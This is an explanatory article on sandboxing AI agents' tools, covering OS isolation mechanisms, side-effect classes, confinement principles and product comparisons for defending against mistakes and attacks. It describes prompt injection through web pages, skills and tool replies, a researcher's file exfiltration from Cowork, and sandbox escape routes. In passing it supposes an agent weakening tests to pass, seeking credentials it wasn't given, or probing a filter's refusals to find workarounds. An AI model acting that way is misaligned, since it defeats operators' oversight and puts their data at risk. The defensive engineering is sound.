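# Sandboxing and distributed scheduling for AI agents: isolating tools and limiting side effects

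## What an agent runtime does and what its tools can damage

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, which are programs that run commands, edit files, search the web or contact other services. The model only produces text. Other software, the *agent runtime*, passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, and manages the agent from start to stop. Sandboxing means running the tools inside a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what the code in it can read, change, use up or contact. Distributed scheduling means deciding when each piece of work runs and on which of many machines. Anyone who runs many agents needs both, because one agent can delete files, leak a password or use up a machine's memory, and agents often share their machines with other work.

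Much of the literature calls the runtime a *harness*. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) defines it as the layer of tools, sandboxes, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops that turns a stateless model into an agent able to carry out long tasks. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026), many of the largest gains in agents' reliability came from changes around the model rather than to the model itself. The harness also carries out the actions the model requests, so it is the natural place to contain their effects.

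### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user types a request, the runtime assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and the arguments each accepts, a description of the sandbox and the working folder, and the request itself. The model then produces either a final message, which ends the turn, or a *tool call*, which is a request to run a command, edit a file or use a service. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model's tool call names the shell tool, the command that prints the file, and the folder in which to run it. The runtime runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model, which can then make another request. One turn can include hundreds of these calls.

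Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Most tools run on the developer's side, where the application receives the model's request, carries it out and returns the result. A few, including web search and a code-execution tool, run on Anthropic's servers. Where a tool runs determines whose machine is exposed when something goes wrong. In both cases, ordinary software handles the request before it takes effect, and can refuse it, record it, or carry it out somewhere harmless.

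Two features of the loop make containment harder. Tool results go into the same prompt as the user's instructions, so a web page or file that the agent reads can influence what it does next. Codex labels messages with roles that indicate how much weight each should have, but these labels only influence the model and cannot block a tool call. The loop can also start without a person. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs in an environment its user controls, and similar systems. Incoming messages or a timer can start these agents, so they may act when nobody is watching.

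A *side effect* is any lasting change that a tool call makes outside the model's text. Anthropic's examples are sending an email, writing a file and updating a record. Bolin points out that a coding agent's side effects are often its main product, since the user wants the edited code more than the message announcing it. A runtime that prevented all side effects would therefore prevent the agent from doing its work.

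### What the operating system already provides

When the runtime acts on a tool call, it runs ordinary programs, which operating systems have restrained for decades. A *process* is a running program with its own memory. The *kernel* is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and divides it among processes.

*Mechanism*, a chapter of Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau's operating-systems textbook (2019), explains how the kernel keeps that control. The processor has two modes. In kernel mode, code can do anything. In user mode, where processes run, trying to command the disk directly raises an exception, and the kernel will probably kill the process. To open a file, a process must instead make a *system call*. It puts the number of the service it wants in an agreed location and executes a special instruction, which jumps into the kernel and raises the privilege level in a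 single step. The kernel checks the number and the arguments, does the work if the rules permit it, and returns to user mode. The process can choose the service but not the address where the kernel starts executing, because it could then jump to the point just after a permission check.

A process stuck in an endless loop never makes a system call, so the kernel cannot rely on system calls alone to regain control of the processor. A hardware timer therefore interrupts the running process every few milliseconds and returns control to the kernel, whose *scheduler* picks the process to run next. A cluster's scheduler is a program that also picks which machine to use.

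A *hypervisor* can add a layer of isolation beneath the kernel by dividing one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. A program that defeats the kernel in its virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor to reach the other virtual machines. A *boundary* is a mechanism that enforces a sandbox's restrictions, such as the kernel, the hypervisor or a filter on network traffic.

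Pirch and colleagues argue that agents need the same treatment. They compare the model to an untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel, and tools to system calls. The processor enforces the kernel's privilege, but an agent runtime is commonly just another process. By default, a shell command that it starts has the same rights over files as the runtime, including the runtime's own settings. A shell command is also much harder to check than a system call, which consists of a number and a few arguments with fixed meanings. The command may contain a whole program, and nobody can reliably tell from a program's text everything it will do.

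### Three sources of harm

The most familiar source is the ordinary mistake. An agent deletes the wrong folder, or takes the live database for the test copy.

Another is an instruction that somebody plants in what the agent reads (*prompt injection*). The instruction may be in a web page, an email or a software package's documentation. It may also be in a *skill*, a packaged description of how to do a task, which can include its own programs. Pirch and colleagues report marketplaces with over a million skills, and cite the security service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026.

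The last source of damage is an agent pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, which can happen without an outsider's involvement or any misunderstanding by the agent. For example, an agent told to make the tests pass might weaken the tests, or look for credentials it wasn't given because they would speed up the job.

A kernel does not need to distinguish bugs from malice. In an example from Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, it must reject a bad memory address from a process in either case. But a boundary that is sufficient against bugs may not be sufficient against deliberate attacks. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described computers with features that prevented mistakes well enough that any remaining breach was probably deliberate. They warned against calling such systems secure.

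Suppose a runtime refuses every shell command that deletes files outside the project folder. This stops an agent that mistypes a path, but does little against a planted instruction to write a Python script that deletes the same files, because the filter checks shell commands and not the contents of scripts. An agent with an unintended goal may find this workaround by itself, since each refusal appears in its next prompt and reveals what the filter catches. Someone who plants an instruction usually has to guess at the agent's environment, while the agent can inspect it and try again. Written rules are even weaker than the filter because, as Pirch and colleagues note, only the model enforces them, so later text can override them.

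Strong boundaries can also fail to prevent harm. A hypervisor protects the host very well against code that tries to take it over. But it doesn't stop an agent with an email tool and permission to read the customer list from following a planted instruction to email that list to a stranger, because the operator allowed each step. So a claim that a sandbox "works" means little unless it specifies the source of harm and the route.

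### Classes of side effect, and one job as an example

Side effects can stay inside the sandbox, reach the shared host (the machine that also runs other sandboxes), or reach the outside world. Here, the outside world includes the operator's own servers elsewhere.

Effects also differ in whether they can be undone. Undoing an effect restores the earlier state. When that is impossible, a *compensating action* may offset the effect, as a refund offsets a payment, although the payment and the refund both remain on the record. Some effects can be neither undone nor offset.

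Zhou and colleagues illustrate their review with an agent that implements a feature, runs the tests and submits the change for review. A slightly longer job covers more of the classes. For example, an agent upgrades a library (other people's code that a project depends on), runs the project's tests, changes the staging database to suit the new version, and emails the team. A staging database is a copy on which developers try changes before making them on the live system.

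| Step | Side effect | Place | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the library | New package files and version number in the project | Inside the sandbox | Undo: restore the old files |
| | New package in a cache that other jobs share | Shared host | Undo, until another job uses the package |
| | Download request reaches a public package registry | Outside world | Neither, though usually harmless |
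| Run the tests | Temporary files and leftover processes | Inside the sandbox | Undo: delete and stop them |
| | Processor time and memory taken from other jobs | Shared host | Neither: stopping the tests frees the machine but does not return the lost time |
| | A badly configured test charges a real card | Outside world | Compensate: refund |
| Change the staging database | New column added | Outside world | Undo: remove it while it is still empty |
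| | Old column deleted | Outside world | Undo from a backup, if one exists |
| Email the team | Colleagues read the message | Outside world | Compensate: send a correction |
| | The message includes a customer's private data | Outside world | Neither |

The classes in the table are less stable than they look. An action can often be undone safely only for a limited time. Once colleagues have entered data in the new column, removing it destroys their work, and restoring a backup erases whatever they have entered since the backup was made. The upgrade can also do more than its rows suggest. Packages may run scripts during installation, and the tests run the new version's code, which perhaps nobody on the team has read. That code has the same permissions as the agent's commands.

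Effects inside the sandbox are mostly safe, but the edited project has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and any bad edits leave with it. For example, an agent might weaken a failing test to finish the job. The operator can undo that with one command, but only if someone notices before the code is deployed.

### Confinement, least privilege and complete mediation

Most of these difficulties are older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives data to a program he does not trust. The program can harm him by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Bad work shows up as wrong output, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of constraining a program so that it cannot leak data the *confinement problem*.

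Lampson listed several ways a program can leak a customer's data. It can write the data to a file that the program's owner collects later, or send the owner a message. It can encode a few bits in the bill for its services, a *legitimate channel* that the customer cannot simply close. It can also alternate between heavy computation and heavy disk use, in a pattern that another program detects from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind a *covert channel*, one that nobody designed to carry information.

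Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of this, but Lampson judged that rule quite impractical because it rules out even calls to the operating system. His weaker rule allows calls to programs that are trustworthy or themselves confined. For channels that must stay open, he required that the customer determine what goes into them, or else accept some leakage and limit its rate.

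In the example job, the email is a legitimate channel. The operator can fix the recipients, but fixing the text too would leave the agent with nothing to write. An agent with no tools would satisfy the strict rule but could not do the job. Any less strict design requires a judgement about how much leakage to tolerate, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

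Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles apply directly to agents. *Least privilege* means that every program runs with only the permissions its job requires. This mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. For the example job, it suggests a credential that opens only the staging database and an email tool that can reach only the team. The principle assumes that somebody knows beforehand what the job requires, but with agents, often nobody does. Pirch and colleagues observe that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Operators are then tempted to grant extra permissions in case the agent needs them.

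*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. Codex sandboxes the shell tool it provides, but users can open a gap by adding tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside programs. Bolin states that Codex does not sandbox these tools, so they must supply their own guardrails. If the agent in the example reaches the database through such a tool, the shell's restrictions do not limit what it does there. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The same caution seems to apply to a runtime that asks a person to approve a command once and then allows it for the rest of the session.

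They presented their principles more as warnings than as absolute rules, and engineers who accept all of them still disagree about where to put the effort. Some favor isolation, running each agent's tools behind a boundary strong enough that even hostile code damages only its own sandbox. Some assume that the agent will sometimes misbehave, and want to withhold the files, credentials and network destinations that would make this harmful. Others want to check each tool call before it runs, because an action can be harmful even when every permission it uses is legitimate. Others expect some bad actions to pass every check, so they favor making actions reversible by saving the earlier state or preparing a compensating action in advance. Still others want to spread agents over many machines to limit the *blast radius*, which is everything that one failing or misbehaving agent can damage.

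## Isolating the machine on which tools run

Filters on shell commands are weak because they have to judge from a program's text what it will do. A sandbox avoids this problem by restricting system calls, which are the only way the program can affect files, the network or other processes. The kernel can refuse each call as it arrives. The operator must decide beforehand which files and connections the job needs, but doesn't have to predict which commands the agent will choose.

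If a sandbox has no route to the live database, an agent can't damage the database by mistaking it for the test copy, following a planted instruction or looking for a shortcut of its own. Persuading the model doesn't help an attacker get past this restriction, because the model takes no part in enforcing it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, distinguishes permission rules, which check a command's text before it runs, from operating-system restrictions, which apply to the running process even when the command does more than its name suggests.

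The mechanisms have also survived years of attacks. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* reports that standard hypervisors, system-call filters and container software held up in the company's products, while parts that its own engineers had built around them failed. This is the company's account of its own incidents and covers only the flaws that somebody found. Still, the large cloud providers, which run code from strangers and have to assume that some of it is hostile, seem to have reached a similar judgement. According to manveerc, in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, Amazon and Microsoft use virtual machines for such work and Google built a substitute kernel.

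### One system call through six kinds of sandbox

Suppose the library upgrade from the earlier example includes an install script that tries to open the developer's private SSH key, a file that lets anyone who has it log in to other machines. Without a sandbox, the script runs with the developer's permissions. It makes a system call with the file's path, the kernel confirms that the developer may read the file, and the script gets the key.

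The lightest sandbox runs the script as an ordinary process under extra kernel rules. Linux has several mechanisms for this, and coding agents often combine them. *Seccomp* runs a small filter on each system call as it enters the kernel. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments, but a file's path is passed as a memory address, which the filter can't follow. Seccomp can therefore block a type of call, such as opening network connections, but can't allow access to one file and block access to another.

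Before the command starts, *Bubblewrap* builds a private file tree out of selected folders, some of them read-only. If the tree leaves out the folder with the key, the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist. *Landlock* keeps the normal tree and attaches a list of permitted folders to the process. The kernel then finds the key but denies access because it isn't in a permitted folder. Any process that the script starts inherits these restrictions and can't remove them. On macOS, *Seatbelt* has the kernel check each operation against a written profile.

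If the rules permit a system call, the ordinary kernel carries it out. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and an exploitable flaw in the code behind any permitted one can give the restricted script control of the machine.

A *container* is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own view of files, network and processes. The kernel creates this view with *namespaces*, which bubblewrap also uses. A container usually brings a complete file tree with its own programs and libraries, so the script looks for the key in the container's home folder, which doesn't contain it. *Control groups* add limits on memory and processor time, which stop a runaway test from starving other jobs. But the host's kernel still handles every system call, so a kernel flaw defeats a container just as it defeats a restricted process. *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide to these tools, recommends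 plain Docker containers only for fully trusted internal tools.

gVisor, from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the script and the real one. This substitute is an ordinary program, written in the language Go, that runs without kernel privileges. It intercepts the script's call and looks up the path in its own file system. If the file is on the host and the sandbox may use it, a separate helper process opens it. The host's kernel never handles the script's call directly, only the much smaller set of calls that gVisor itself makes. To get out, the script would normally have to exploit a flaw in gVisor and then another in what gVisor can still reach. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a post on gVisor's own site, run an agent as root, the all-powerful user, because root inside gVisor has no such power on the host. The extra layer slows programs that make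 many system calls, by 10 to 30 percent according to *Agent Sandboxing*, and gVisor doesn't yet implement every Linux call.

A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few emulated devices, built to start quickly. Amazon's Firecracker is the best-known program for running them. In a microVM, the guest kernel (the one inside the virtual machine) handles the script's call by searching a file system on a virtual disk. To read data from that disk, it sends a request to an emulated device, and the Firecracker process on the host reads the corresponding block from a file. The request identifies the block by number, not by path, so the script has no way to refer to the developer's key on the host.

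If the script exploits a flaw in the guest kernel, it gains control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must exploit a flaw in the processor's virtualization features, in KVM (the part of the Linux kernel that manages virtual machines), or in Firecracker's device code. Firecracker also runs under seccomp filters and a wrapper called the jailer, which confines the process in case a guest takes it over.

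A full virtual machine works the same way and can also emulate devices such as screens, USB ports and older disk controllers. This lets it run an unmodified desktop system, but each device adds host code that a hostile guest can probe. Many full virtual machines also share a folder with the host. When the guest opens a file in that folder, a program on the host opens the real one. This program has to resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it checks whether the path is allowed. Otherwise, Anthropic warns, a link inside the shared folder can lead to a file outside it.

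With WebAssembly, a developer instead compiles a program into instructions for an abstract machine, and a *runtime* translates these for the real processor. The instructions include no system call. The program can only call functions that the runtime provides, and it can only read and write its own block of memory. Under WASI, a common standard for such functions, a program opens files relative to folders that the runtime has opened for it. The install script could not reach the key because it would have no folder that leads there. For a permitted file, the runtime makes the ordinary system call itself. The host is safe as long as the runtime translates the instructions correctly and none of the functions it provides does more than intended.

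Existing software must be recompiled to run in WebAssembly, and much of what a coding agent uses, such as package managers and browsers, is built for a full operating system. In *AI Sandbox Landscape*, zozo123 recommends WebAssembly for short pieces of generated code that should call only what the developer has deliberately exposed.

### What each boundary costs and depends on

AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* describes a sandbox as an enforceable contract, which depends on the components that enforce it. The table lists these components and their overhead. The start times come from *Agent Sandboxing*, which gives no dates or measurements for them, so they are orders of magnitude at best. The guide has no figures for memory overhead, so the last column lists what each sandbox keeps in memory besides the tools.

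| Sandbox | What handles the call to open a file | Flaws that would let code out | Start time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Host kernel, with extra rules | Any reachable part of the host kernel | Under 10 ms | Almost nothing |
| Container | Host kernel, in a private file tree | Any reachable part of the host kernel, or the software that sets up the container | Under 100 ms | Separate copies of programs and libraries |
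| gVisor | Substitute kernel | The substitute kernel, then something it can still reach on the host | Under 100 ms | One substitute kernel |
| Firecracker microVM | Guest kernel | Processor virtualization, KVM, or a few emulated devices and then the jailer | About 125 ms, or under 5 ms from a saved state | One guest kernel and a small device program |
| Full virtual machine | Guest kernel, or a host program for shared folders | Processor virtualization, the hypervisor, many emulated devices, or folder sharing | No estimate | One guest kernel, a full operating system and a larger device program |
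| WebAssembly | The runtime | The runtime, or a function it provides | No estimate | The program's own block of memory |

Even the strongest boundaries in the table depend on regular updates. Vaughan (2026), a practitioner who writes about Codex, summarizes a comparison of five sandbox products in which Arrakis had stayed on the same hypervisor version for at least 471 days and the self-hosted edition of E2B had gone 399 days without moving to a newer engine. An engine's developers may fix a flaw the day they learn of it, but a product's users stay exposed until its maker adopts the fix. gVisor's fixes appeared 165 to 458 days before the flaws received public identifiers, so an operator who waited for those identifiers before updating would have run vulnerable versions for months after a fix was available. An up-to-date container may therefore be safer in practice than an unmaintained microVM,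 although no measurement in these sources settles the comparison.

None of these sandboxes fully closes the covert channels that worried Lampson, either, because sandboxes on one machine usually share its processor. This matters much more for preventing leaks between customers than for keeping a developer's agent from deleting files.

### Putting one boundary inside another

Operators often nest these sandboxes. A company that rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider and runs containers on it has two boundaries. The provider's hypervisor protects other customers, while the containers keep the company's own jobs apart. Kata Containers combines the two by running each container in its own small virtual machine.

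The second boundary helps most when it can't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose an attacker has one chance in a hundred of defeating a container and one in a hundred of defeating the virtual machine around it. If the two attacks depend on unrelated flaws, the chance of defeating both is one in ten thousand. But if the inner and outer sandboxes both rely on the host's kernel, as bubblewrap does inside an ordinary container, a single kernel flaw may defeat both, and the chance stays close to one in a hundred. Even then, the inner sandbox can protect against mistakes in the outer one's setup, and its filters can make the flawed part of the kernel unreachable.

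Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. According to Anthropic, only the two that operate outside the guest kernel would still work if an agent gained full control of the guest. Anthropic kept the other four simple because these two provide most of the protection.

Nesting can also make a risky tool usable. Docker, which builds and runs containers, needs broad privileges. Perot and Chen wanted to use a browser project whose code they did not trust, so they ran Docker inside a gVisor sandbox, built the project there, and copied out only the finished image, the package of files from which a container starts. The inner Docker had every privilege it needed, but only over gVisor's substitute kernel. They then had to run the browser in gVisor too, because building a program in isolation doesn't make it harmless.

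The inner layer sometimes has to be weaker than it would be alone. Inside an unprivileged container, bubblewrap can't create a new list of running processes, so Claude Code's users have to switch on a mode that lets sandboxed commands see information about the container's other processes. Anthropic advises this only where the outer container already provides enough isolation. Codex can drop its inner layer altogether. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a mode that enforces no local file restrictions and relies on an outer container or microVM. If a user chooses that mode without an outer sandbox, nothing restricts the agent's access to files.

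### Sandboxes on the user's own computer

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, runs code on the company's servers in gVisor containers that last for one session. This leaves little risk to the user, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also makes the agent less useful, since the agent has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. A coding agent on a laptop has to change those files, so its sandbox must let it write to the project folder. The developer will later run, outside the sandbox, whatever the agent has written there.

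Claude Code sandboxes shell commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can read most files, write inside the project and a few other folders, and use the network only through a filter that prompts the user to approve new destinations. The install script from the example could therefore read the SSH key unless the user had blocked access to it, but it would still need a permitted way to send the key out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that an agent needs both file and network restrictions, because open network access lets a hijacked agent leak keys, and open file access lets it escape the sandbox and regain network access.

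The same post, from October 2025, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. Claude Code normally asks before it runs most commands, but with the sandbox on it can run them without asking, because the operating system limits what they can do. The figure counts interruptions at one company and does not directly measure prevented damage. The reduction probably still matters for safety, because people who face a long series of prompts stop reading them, and they are more likely to pay attention when there are fewer.

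Those savings depend on a sandbox with a narrow scope. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, and it is off by default. On Windows it works only inside the Linux subsystem. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool. Local servers that add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also run outside the sandbox, with all of the user's rights. So do *hooks*, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session.

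Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and the project's settings file contained a hook. Claude Code read the settings during startup and ran the hook before it showed the prompt to trust the folder. A sandbox around shell commands could not have stopped the hook, because the hook ran outside it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads the project's settings or runs its hooks.

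Commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a sandbox restriction makes a command fail, the agent can request to retry it outside. Depending on the mode, a person or a second model reviews the request. But if a user has already approved every use of a command, such as the download tool curl, its retries run unsandboxed without a prompt. Users can also exempt chosen commands from the sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside it, for example, so a developer may exempt the command that starts the project's containers. That command takes its instructions from a file in the project folder, which the agent can edit. And if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Administrators can enforce settings across a company that disable both the retry and this fallback.

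A command that can write to a shell startup file or to the agent's settings can also leave instructions there that run outside the sandbox later. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes how its *sandbox runtime*, a separate package that can enclose the whole of Claude Code, blocks writes to several such files. On macOS the runtime checks each write, so it also protects these files in projects that the agent creates during the session. On Linux it lists the files to protect at launch, so it doesn't protect those in projects created afterwards. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

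Codex follows the same general plan, but OpenAI states that it applies the sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, using Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux and a native sandbox on Windows. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates what commands can technically do from when the agent must ask. According to *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (Vaughan, 2026), the default mode permits reading everywhere and writing only in declared folders, so the install script could read the SSH key here too. Descriptions of the Linux mechanism vary because OpenAI has changed it. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported Landlock for files and seccomp for the network, while Mintlify describes both an older and a newer version. As in Claude Code, MCP tools stay outside the sandbox.

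### A virtual machine on the desktop, and what it hides

Process sandboxes suit developers partly because developers can judge which exceptions to allow. Anthropic decided that it couldn't reasonably expect this of Cowork's users, who may never have seen a shell command, so it gave Cowork a full virtual machine. The user picks a folder, and the virtual machine receives only that folder and the agent's settings from the disk. An administrator or user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but no deletions. The install script would not find the SSH key unless the user had shared the folder that contains it.

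In the first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic saw an advantage in this over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, and where a planted instruction or a tired user can lead that process to make an exception. With everything inside, no outside process could make exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and the agent couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop out and left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts the code's access to files and the network. That seems right for the code, but the loop now runs directly on the user's computer, so the design alone no longer guarantees that no outside process can make exceptions.

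Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine tended to break them, and some needed to connect to programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs.

The virtual machine created a different problem for companies, because the isolation that contains the agent's code also blocks their security monitoring. Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* software on employees' computers to watch processes and files for signs of an attack. This software runs on the host, where the whole virtual machine appears as a single hypervisor process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, but concedes that they don't replace live monitoring.

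Better logs from the agent runtime could narrow the gap. OpenAI sends Codex's logs to its own security team, including records of how often the network sandbox blocks a connection. Such logs can show what the agent was trying to do, which a record of system calls rarely can. But a compromised runtime could falsify them, and host monitoring exists partly to catch software whose own logs are false. A company with strict monitoring rules might reasonably prefer a process sandbox, where its monitoring software can observe commands, even though the boundary is weaker.

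### Scoring sandboxes by layer

Calling a product "sandboxed" conveys little, because sandboxes use many different mechanisms and allow many exceptions. Willison has long complained that few sandbox products have documentation good enough to show how far to trust them, and he praised Anthropic's post *How we contain Claude across products* as an exception. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a community project by georgebuilds, tries to make products comparable by dividing sandboxing into seven layers and giving each product two scores per layer. *Strength*, from 0 to 4, measures how hard the restriction is to bypass, and *granularity*, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust it.

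TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and spells out the strength scale. A score of 0 means no enforcement. At 1, the restricted program can simply ignore the rule. At 2, software enforces it in a way the program can't bypass from inside but an operator could reconfigure. A 3 requires the kernel to enforce the rule irreversibly, and a 4 means that the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox at all. In the taxonomy's scores for two products, the digit before the point is strength and the digit after it granularity:

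| Layer | E2B (hosted microVMs) | Claude Code (on a laptop) |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4.2 | None |
| Files | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Network | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Credentials | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Control of individual actions | None | 2.3 |
| Logs and audit | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The microVM product is clearly better separated from the host than the other product, but it scores lower on several layers above that. Under the taxonomy, a product addresses data theft only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2 for strength. Neither product meets this standard, because both let the agent read the secrets it works with. georgebuilds concludes that the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and exposed credentials gives a false sense of security.

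The project recommends stacking products and taking the higher score at each layer. This is a useful first guide, but it assumes that both products enclose the same processes. Claude Code's score of 3.3 for files applies to its shell commands, but an MCP server running beside them isn't restricted in this way, and one number per layer can't show the difference. The rule also gives no credit for a second boundary of equal strength, even if an attacker would need an unrelated flaw to defeat it. TechRadar adds that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, and that nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than tests. The project offers a program for testing a real sandbox, and labels its first version as pending community review.

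### Tools outside the boundary and services beyond it

The main objection to isolation is that a virtual machine around the shell does not restrict tools that run outside it or services that the agent may call from inside it. For tools, a fairly good answer is to put them inside the boundary too. Anthropic says that sandboxing shell commands is not enough for unattended work, and recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, so that file tools, hooks and MCP servers share one boundary. Pirch and colleagues describe a class of products that put an existing agent inside a secure runtime, because adding security to the agent itself is difficult and error-prone.

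They also found that all four agents they tested enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Whoever took over that code could also bypass the file rules, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's internal rules. One of the four, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, belonged to the class with an outer runtime, so wrapping an agent limits what a takeover can reach but evidently doesn't repair the separation inside the agent.

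Enclosing everything also puts the runtime and any credentials it holds in the same sandbox as the code the agent writes. OpenAI warns users of its Agents API that this code can read the key given to its environment, and tells them to keep their main application key elsewhere. Willison has explored the opposite arrangement, an "external sandbox", in which the agent stays outside and only the code it executes runs inside. This protects the runtime from the code but leaves the runtime's own tools unconfined. For both protections, an operator can put one boundary around the whole agent and another around its commands. Even then, some tools will probably stay outside, as Cowork's local servers did, because their purpose is to reach something on the host.

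Services are a harder problem because any program outside the sandbox that accepts requests from inside can act with rights that the sandboxed code lacks. Some of these services run on the same machine. A command that can contact the host's Docker service can use it to start a container with access to the whole disk. On macOS, a command with permission to send Apple Events, the messages by which applications control one another, can make another application launch programs unsandboxed. Claude Code blocks Apple Events by default and warns against opening the Docker connection. In these cases, the sandbox can still solve the problem by blocking the channel, but this also blocks any work that needs it.

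An operator can't close the channel when the agent's job requires the service. Perot and Chen asked an agent inside gVisor to take a screenshot of a website. The agent couldn't show the picture in the chat interface, so it uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. The website was public, but an agent could have uploaded a picture of a confidential document in the same way while gVisor worked as designed. Cowork had a more serious version of this problem. Its virtual machine had to let the agent reach Anthropic's own interface, and an outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account over that connection.

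Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, explain why a stronger boundary would not have helped. An instruction planted in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. A permitted write to a file looks the same to the kernel whether its content came from the user or from an attacker. They argue for their own design, an additional layer that tracks where information came from, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, compared 14 sandboxes for a security company and reached the compatible view that isolation protects the host from the sandbox but leaves whatever is inside the sandbox exposed.

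This objection matters more for jobs that have effects outside the sandbox. For an agent that compiles code and runs tests, a microVM contains most of what can go wrong, including hostile packages and runaway processes. But the library upgrade also changes a staging database on another machine and emails the team. A microVM wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong column in that database, because the operator opened the connection for the agent and supplied the password.

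## Limiting what a sandboxed agent can reach

A password with narrower access might have protected that column, but a stronger sandbox would not have. Suppose one agent runs in a microVM with an open internet connection and a password for every database the company owns. Another does the same job in an ordinary container that can contact only the staging database, with a password that works nowhere else. The first agent is less likely to take over its host, but it can delete or publish the live customer records without attacking the host. The second would have to escape from its container first.

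Some engineers therefore worry less about the type of sandbox than about what the agent can reach from it. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, points out that even a small job, such as upgrading a library, needs a network, credentials and a way to return the finished work, and that an agent can do harm through each of these. Limits on reach still depend on isolation, because they are useless if the agent can get around them. The disagreement is mostly about where to put more effort once a reasonable sandbox is in place.

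### From no network to an inspecting proxy

The safest starting point is to allow no *egress*, which is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. A container can run without a network connection, and a Firecracker microVM without a network card. The sandbox then has one local channel to the host, where a *proxy*, a program that makes connections for other programs, forwards only the requests that its rules allow. Anthropic's deployment guide describes this arrangement for both kinds of sandbox. Some programs ignore the proxy, as Node.js's standard function for fetching web pages does by default. Their requests would go straight to the internet over an ordinary network connection, but they fail in a sandbox that has none.

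Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use the same default. Their sandboxes should be able to contact only the model's API, the interface programs use to send it requests. The testers should verify this before every evaluation, since a mistake in the settings can leave internet access open without anyone noticing.

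When a job needs more access, the operator can filter traffic by address and port. Every packet carries a numeric destination address and usually a port number that indicates the kind of service, and a filter in the kernel can compare both with a list. DeepSeek uses a separate list for each task, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). But operators choose services by name, and a service's addresses change. Unrelated sites may also share an address. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, concludes that address rules are not enough for outside services.

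Address rules still help block destinations that almost no agent should contact. On a rented cloud machine, for example, a metadata service at a fixed address can give credentials to programs that request them. Ghosh's proxy blocks that address and all private addresses, even if the operator has put them on the allowlist.

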